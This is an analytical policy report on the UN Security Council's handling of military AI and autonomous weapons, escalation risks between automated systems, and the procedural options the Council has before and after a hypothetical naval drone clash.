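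The new group met for the first time on 18 November 2026, more than three years after Zeng had suggested something similar. Security Council Report proposed a version that would cover AI, cyber threats and other new technologies together, and could meet ahead of mandate renewals or after a serious incident. It could also consider future military uses of technologies such as quantum computing and advanced robotics. This would give members who choose to attend some of the anticipation and expert advice that the 2024 statement lost.

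Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) page for that day. He had made almost the same appeal to them in December 2024.

In other respects Guterres had to ask for less than before. In December 2024 he wanted new prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in September 2025 he still hoped for a binding treaty within a year. A few days before the November debate, about 100 countries failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding treaty. He could now only call for those negotiations to begin urgently, as Xinhua reported. He also told the Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability,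 an excuse a government might try after an automatic gun shoots down an aircraft.

### What speakers have said about speed and escalation

Speakers at these meetings often mention speed, but they usually mean how fast the technology is improving. Guterres said in December 2024 that technology would never again move as slowly as it was moving then. Geiss said that electricity grids had taken half a century to reach 100 million homes, while ChatGPT had reached as many in two months, and concluded that policymakers have far less time to react. Policymakers still have months or years to write laws, whereas machine speed matters to a duty officer who has 20 seconds to act.

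A few speakers have addressed the second problem. Cassis said in October 2024 that combining AI with technology that links brains to computers would allow "ultra-fast decision-making" and raise questions about who controls such decisions in war. Guterres said in September 2025 that cyberattacks using AI could destroy essential infrastructure in minutes. In the same debate, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, warned that AI in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems risked "escalation without warning". Britain and Pakistan also spoke of escalation or shrinking time for decisions.

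El Salvador came closest to describing the mechanism. Its representative said, according to a UN transcript of the debate's third day, that automation could lead to "unintentional conflicts and reduce opportunities for de-escalation", and that faster responses dangerously reduce the room for manoeuvre. To prevent this, he wanted people to keep a meaningful part in command and control. He also warned of faulty or manipulated data, which matches the problem of decoys and false signals. But he described one side's systems becoming too fast, not what happens when those systems interact with another side's.

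Guterres made the clearest statement about miscalculation in December 2024, when he said that an AI arms race "creates fertile ground for misunderstanding, miscalculation and mistakes". Two months earlier, Geiss had said that the Council could help to prevent miscalculation, loss of control and lack of awareness by studying technologies early. Neither explained how a miscalculation might happen or which weapons were most likely to cause one.

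Nuclear weapons have come up more regularly, mostly because Guterres raises them each time. His wording has varied in a way that matters.

| Meeting | What Guterres said about AI and nuclear weapons | Whether it covers warning systems |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | States must avoid combining the two at all costs | Probably |
| September 2025 | People, not machines, must make any decision on use | No |
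| November 2026 | Putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications is "a recipe for catastrophe", and people alone must decide on use | Yes, if they count as part of command and control |

The 2025 version resembles what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, and neither covers the software that reports an attack. Brazil's representative addressed that software two days after Guterres spoke, saying that millions of lives could be "at the mercy of a software error" if flawed AI entered nuclear early-warning systems or had authority to launch. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that warning computers can falsely report an attack even without AI.

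All these remarks were short. Guterres's speech of December 2024 ran to about 1,000 words, including a 12-word sentence on miscalculation and 21 words on nuclear weapons. Of the first six governments to speak on the third day of the Korean debate, Brazil, Nepal and El Salvador mentioned the subject, in around 100 words altogether, or about 4% of what the six said. On this subject, Nepal said only that "autonomous military technologies may trigger unintended escalations", in a list of risks that also included lost jobs and social unrest. These samples are too small to estimate the share for all the meetings, and it may well have been higher when Pakistan spoke about its own recent fighting.

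A brief statement does not prove that a government is indifferent, since each speaker has only a few minutes for a subject that ranges from farming to nuclear war, and a government may leave out what it considers obvious. But when a speaker only lists risks, the other members have nothing to answer. If El Salvador had asked the naval powers which of their ships could fire without human approval, each would have had to reply or visibly decline.

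The choice of briefers probably contributed. The nine outsiders who briefed the four formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 were scientists and company heads or founders. They knew how models learn and fail. None was there as a naval officer, a missile-warning officer or a specialist in crises between states, so nobody was well placed to explain why a ship's crew switches to automatic mode or what the other side sees when it does. Geiss, whose institute studies disarmament, had the most relevant expertise, but he briefed a meeting on science in general.

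Council members have spoken more practically when responding to a specific incident. In September 2024, thousands of pagers and other devices exploded in Lebanon over two days, killing and injuring many people. Lebanon blamed Israel and described the explosions as a large-scale cyberattack. At an urgent meeting requested by Algeria, Russia said that the world was "not powerless" against such misuse of technology. It urged Lebanon to use the UN's directory of cyber contacts and urged other states to answer Lebanon's requests promptly. Russia usually argues against Council discussions of cyber threats, but this time it recommended a tool for finding out what had happened and lowering tension. The directory could not have prevented the explosions, which were a deliberate attack, but Russia's advice was more practical than most of what governments said about escalation in the general debates.

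### What the Council has agreed on

In March 2026, Security Council Report counted only one standalone Council text on technology, the Swiss presidential statement. Its *UN Documents for Technologies* page lists the same one. From then until early December 2026, no resolution or presidential statement on AI itself, or on escalation between automated systems, became publicly known.

The Council does mention technology in resolutions on other subjects. Security Council Report has collected agreed wording from them, much of which concerns terrorists who recruit online and false information that endangers civilians or UN missions. In resolution 2617 of 2021, the Council noted with concern that terrorists increasingly misuse drones to attack infrastructure and public places. In resolution 2663 of 2022, it expressed concern that non-state groups might exploit rapid advances in science to obtain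 weapons of mass destruction.

Drafters can build on such wording, because members are more willing to repeat a phrase than to approve a new one. But it is of very little use for the strait, because a resolution about terrorists' drones does not apply to a surveillance drone that a navy has lost by accident, or to the warship that shoots it down.

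## What more the Council could do, and what stands in the way

The Security Council is far too slow to interrupt an exchange between machines. In one of its fastest decisions, it demanded that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the day of the invasion. Its emergency meeting on the Russian drones in Poland in September 2025, which Global Issues covered live, began more than two days after the incursion. Two systems with a loop time of 2 seconds could complete 86,400 rounds in two days if they had the ammunition, though the ship in the earlier example ran out after 34 seconds.

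The Council can still act before a clash, while governments are deciding how to set their weapons, or after one, while they are deciding whether to retaliate. Most of the preparation needs only a few willing members. The stronger measures after a clash need a vote, and a permanent member could veto them.

### Before anyone has fired

Several governments want the Secretary-General to report to the Council regularly. South Korea suggested this for cyber threats in June 2024, and the United Arab Emirates proposed an annual report, according to Security Council Report. To make a formal request, members would have to agree on a text, and in October 2024 they could not agree even on a mild version. But the Secretary-General already writes reports on cyber threats and military AI for the General Assembly, and the Council could discuss those. To be useful for the strait, a report would have to do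 more than list technologies. For example, it could count dangerous encounters involving uncrewed ships and aircraft and record whether the governments called each other afterwards.

Members can also make joint pledges without a Council decision. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico held the presidency in consecutive months in 2021 and pledged to give priority to women, peace and security throughout. More than 20 current and former members have endorsed those commitments, though not all have followed through. Security Council Report proposes a similar pledge on technology, with an annual open debate and a handover note from each participating presidency.

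Handover matters because the governments most interested in AI keep leaving the Council. Switzerland, South Korea and Slovenia have finished their terms, and Denmark and Greece leave at the end of December 2026. From January 2027, France will be the only signatory of the 2025 four-member statement still on the Council.

The informal expert group that first met in November 2026 could preserve some of this knowledge. Its chairs can circulate a summary without everyone's approval. It could also draw on UNIDIR, whose Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security is about six months old (UNIDIR, 2026). The group could usefully take diplomats through an encounter like the one in the strait, with naval officers explaining when a crew switches to automatic mode. But attendance is voluntary, so the governments with the most relevant ships could stay away.

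Of the texts on military AI that the Council might adopt, a call to keep people in control of nuclear decisions probably has the best chance. Four of the five permanent members have already pledged this in some form, so much would depend on Russia. In January 2022 Russia joined the other four in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and that they intended to strengthen their safeguards against unintended use of nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, so agreement on such words does not require or produce good relations. A text that also covered early-warning software would reduce the danger more, but it would apply to systems that all five keep secret.

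A duty to notify other states of incidents would be more useful in the strait. The UN's closest equivalent is its directory of cyber contacts, which states are not obliged to use. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971, when they agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war.

For automated weapons, the reporting duty could apply whenever one fires on another state's ship, aircraft or territory without a specific order, whether or not it uses AI. The deadline could be as short as an hour if the weapon's owner only had to say at first that something had happened and that it was investigating. Even so, a government might delay admitting a mistake, as India did over its stray missile in 2022. The Council could recommend such a rule in a presidential statement. To bind every UN member,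 it would need a resolution, which would revive the complaint that fifteen states were legislating for the rest.

The Council might find it easier to adopt Morocco's suggestion, a measure like resolution 1540 for armed groups' use of AI, than limits on states' own forces. China asked the Council in the same debate to give priority to misuse by terrorists and criminals. But the measure would not restrain A and B, because they are governments.

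The measure might help indirectly by making it harder to obtain the tools for faking an attack by one navy on another, which a group could try if it wanted the two to fight. It would be harder to enforce than the nuclear rules, because guards can count and lock up uranium, whereas anyone who has a piece of software can copy it.

### After the first exchange

In July 2026 the Council debated how to more consistently use its tools for settling disputes peacefully, according to Global Issues. Those tools include fact-finding under Article 34. In the strait, investigators would need to get both systems' logs before either navy updated its software or repaired the ships, and they would need people who could read the logs.

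Investigations at sea can take much longer than a crisis. The South Korean warship Cheonan sank on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea investigated with foreign experts and blamed a North Korean torpedo. On 9 July, 15 weeks after the sinking, the Council issued a presidential statement condemning the attack. The Council expressed concern about the investigators' findings but also noted North Korea's denial, and it did not say who was responsible. South Korea did not retaliate with force, so the delay did less harm than it might have if two armed fleets had still been facing each other.

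Technical investigators have helped the UN attribute attacks, but vetoes have ended their work. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint body with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. The body closed after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year the OPCW's members voted to give the job to their own organisation, where no permanent member of the Council has a veto. Investigators of automated weapons might likewise last longer if their authority came from outside the Council.

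UN experts have also attributed cyber operations. For years, a panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea documented how the country's hackers stole money that helped pay for its weapons programmes. In May 2022 the United States proposed tighter sanctions, including measures against this hacking. Thirteen Council members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024.

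An independent study for a 2025 ministerial meeting on peacekeeping made the more ambitious suggestion that UN missions could help governments identify who was behind cyberattacks. Security Council Report found the reaction mixed and thinks a shortage of money will make the idea hard to pursue soon.

A demand for a ceasefire would have to cover automatic weapons as well as the navies that own them. If both navies stopped shooting but left their guns in automatic mode, a stray drone could restart the fight. Outsiders cannot see which mode a gun is in, but satellites can show how far apart two fleets are, so the Council could demand that they separate by a set distance, such as 100 kilometres. Either side might still refuse. Iran took a year to accept the Council's 1987 demand for a ceasefire with Iraq, and did so two weeks after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

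### A clash between two members' drones

Suppose armed drones from A and B fire on each other over the strait, and the wreckage kills four people in a fishing boat. Each government says its drones acted in self-defence, and neither says it ordered the first shot.

| Step | Likely timing | Support needed | Could a veto stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Council member raises the clash in closed consultations | Same day | None | No |
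| Public meeting | One to three days | Nine votes, if anyone objects | No |
| Closed dialogue with officials from A and B | First week | Broad cooperation, but no vote | No |
| Presidential statement urging restraint | Days to weeks | All fifteen members | No vote to veto, but any member can block it |
| Investigation under Article 34 | Weeks | Nine votes | Yes, although a permanent member that is a party should abstain |
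| Binding demand to cease fire | Hours to weeks | Nine votes | Yes, even by a party to the fight |
| Emergency session of the General Assembly | Days after a veto | Nine Council votes, or a majority of UN members | No |

Any Council member can raise a subject under "any other business" in closed consultations, even if it is not on the agenda. Estonia, Britain and the United States did this in March 2020 to discuss a cyberattack on Georgia that had happened more than four months earlier. If no member wants to raise the clash, the Secretary-General can bring it to the Council under Article 99 of the Charter.

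The closed dialogue may be the most useful step in the first week. Council members would hear from both governments in private, where A's officials could say that their drones had been operating automatically, which those officials might find hard to admit in public while B was demanding an apology. Security Council Report suggests this format for major cyber incidents between states, partly because it is less politically sensitive than a formal meeting.

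If A and B are both ordinary members without a protector among the permanent five, the Council could take every step in the table. If A is a permanent member, it should abstain on the investigation because it is a party to the dispute, but that rule does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII. A could therefore be obliged to let the Council investigate who fired first and still veto an order to stop firing. B is worse off if A is instead an ally of a permanent member, because that member is not a party to the dispute and can veto both the investigation and the order.

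After a veto, supporters of a ceasefire could turn to the General Assembly. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly through a procedural vote. On 2 March, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand, since the Assembly could only make recommendations. In a crisis in the strait, the same route would probably take about a week. That might be soon enough to influence two governments that wanted a way to stop, but not a government that had already decided to fight.

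### Five gaps in the Council's machinery

Practical gaps, as well as vetoes, can delay the Council. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, identifies five, some of which would matter more than others after a clash between automated systems.

| Gap | What it could mean in the strait | A possible remedy |
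|---|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise | Diplomats cannot tell a malfunction from a system working as designed | The informal expert group |
| AI does not consistently feature in work on particular countries | Reports on a tense region may leave out its armed uncrewed boats | A standard question for UN officials who brief the Council |
| Difficulty in establishing responsibility | Both navies' records show only self-defence | A list of investigators, agreed in advance |
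| Little clarity about what counts as a threat to the peace | Members argue about the law while the fleets remain close together | An agreed set of warning signs |
| Slow use of AI in the Council's own work | Monitors take days to compare ship tracks with satellite images | AI tools for monitoring ceasefires |

The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends adapting existing tools because it thinks the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item. In its view, the Council has most of the tools it needs but lacks the political will to use them differently. It expects the last gap to cause the least conflict. On 2 September 2026, the Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Better monitoring would do little to prevent the first shot between two fleets, though it could help keep them apart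 after a clash.

The paper also argues that debates help even when they lead to no decision. When states keep using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly, they may gradually create customary law, which binds states without a treaty. But customary law also depends on what states do, so speeches about human control are unlikely to outlaw the use of automatic guns as long as navies rely on them and defend their use.

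### Why the permanent members hold back

The permanent members would be restricting their own forces, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation expects those that are developing military AI to resist regulation. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, so a sponsor would mainly have to satisfy the United States, Russia and China, whose objections differ.

At the Council's meeting with AI company heads in September 2026, the United States called itself the leader in frontier superintelligence and again rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States' agreement with China that month on a channel for AI incidents suggests it accepts some arrangements with a rival if it negotiates them directly.

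Russia says it wants the General Assembly and specialised forums to do the work. Its concern about the Council's mandate may be sincere, but its record elsewhere suggests that the choice of forum is not the main obstacle. Klare reported that Russia's representative at the Assembly-backed exchange on military AI in June 2026 was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. In November, Russia refused to let the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons use the word "negotiate".

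China sounds more favourable. At the September meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony". China wanted technology companies to accept public oversight. But the Geneva Graduate Institute considers China's support for cooperation more nuanced than its public position suggests. When the Council discussed ransomware in 2024, China thought other forums were better suited to such a technical subject. It also defines autonomous weapons narrowly, so it could support general principles and still oppose a text that affected its own ships.

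Elected members have less to lose than permanent members. Liberia told the September meeting that any technology affecting war-fighting and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that the Council could not wait for a collapse. If the ten elected members vote together, they have the nine votes needed to hold a meeting, or to adopt a resolution if no permanent member vetoes it.

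The positions of the three most reluctant powers, the United States, Russia and China, still overlap in part. A Council statement could encourage governments to warn one another quickly about accidents, leave each to choose its own controls, and create no new institution. It would be consistent with the American preference for direct dealings, Russia's insistence on national control and China's calls for cooperation. Such a statement would be weak, but it would at least give navies that had promised to warn one another a reason to set up telephone lines for doing so.

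### What the Assembly and Geneva leave to the Council

The General Assembly has worked on military AI more continuously than the Council. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 led to a report by the Secretary-General in June 2025, and resolution 80/58, a year after the first, proposed the exchange in Geneva. Over three days, participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. According to Klare, they reached no consensus but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states prepare possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

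Governments discuss cyber operations in a separate forum. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* covers that forum's first substantive meeting, in July 2026, where topics included confidence-building and the contact directory. Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties.

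That treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision that participants describe very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the decision a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, took a view between these two.

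The wording explains much of the disagreement. *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that on the first day Guterres asked for progress towards "negotiating a legally binding instrument" with clear prohibitions and restrictions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that goal disappeared during the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised a treaty. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. The expert group will write the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

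The group had been working since 2023 on elements of a possible instrument and now has to produce the instrument itself, which is a modest advance. It is still a failure compared with what most governments wanted. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Both the drafting and the final decision require consensus, so any party, including Russia or the United States, can block a binding result again in 2028.

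A good treaty would help in the strait. The Red Cross has proposed limits on the targets, duration and area of autonomous attacks. These resemble the software limits that could have stopped A's gun from firing at a slow drone. States could try to agree on such a treaty outside the CCW, as some campaigners want, but it would not bind the navies of states that stayed out.

These forums can write or recommend general rules, but none is set up to deal with two particular fleets after a clash. Each also covers its own subject, while a single crisis may involve an autonomous boat, warning software and a cyberattack on the same day. The Council could consider all three together and demand that the two navies separate.

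### Fourteen years on small arms

The Council can take more than a decade to agree on a general subject. It first debated small arms as a separate subject in September 1999 and adopted its first thematic resolution on them in September 2013. At that pace, a first resolution on AI would come in 2037, fourteen years after the British meeting of July 2023.

The Council has done less on AI than it had on small arms at the same stage. Within a little over three years of its first small-arms debate, it had adopted presidential statements asking the Secretary-General for recommendations and then for a report on how those recommendations were being carried out. More than three years after its first AI meeting, it has only the Swiss statement on science in general. Progress on small arms also stalled. Security Council Report counts six presidential statements between 1999 and 2007, followed by several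 years in which the subject was largely absent from the agenda. In 2005 the Secretary-General proposed a small committee to coordinate the Council's work with the Assembly's, but nobody set it up. The second thematic resolution, in 2015, passed with the minimum nine votes.

The comparison understates what the Council can do in a particular conflict. It imposed an arms embargo in Sierra Leone in June 1998, before it first debated small arms as a subject. Similarly, it could demand that two navies separate even if it had never adopted a resolution on AI.

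A disaster can also speed up the writing of general rules. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which imposed wide-ranging counter-terrorism duties on every state. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. A deadly clash might lead to a notification rule for automated weapons just as quickly, but the rule would come too late for the crews involved.
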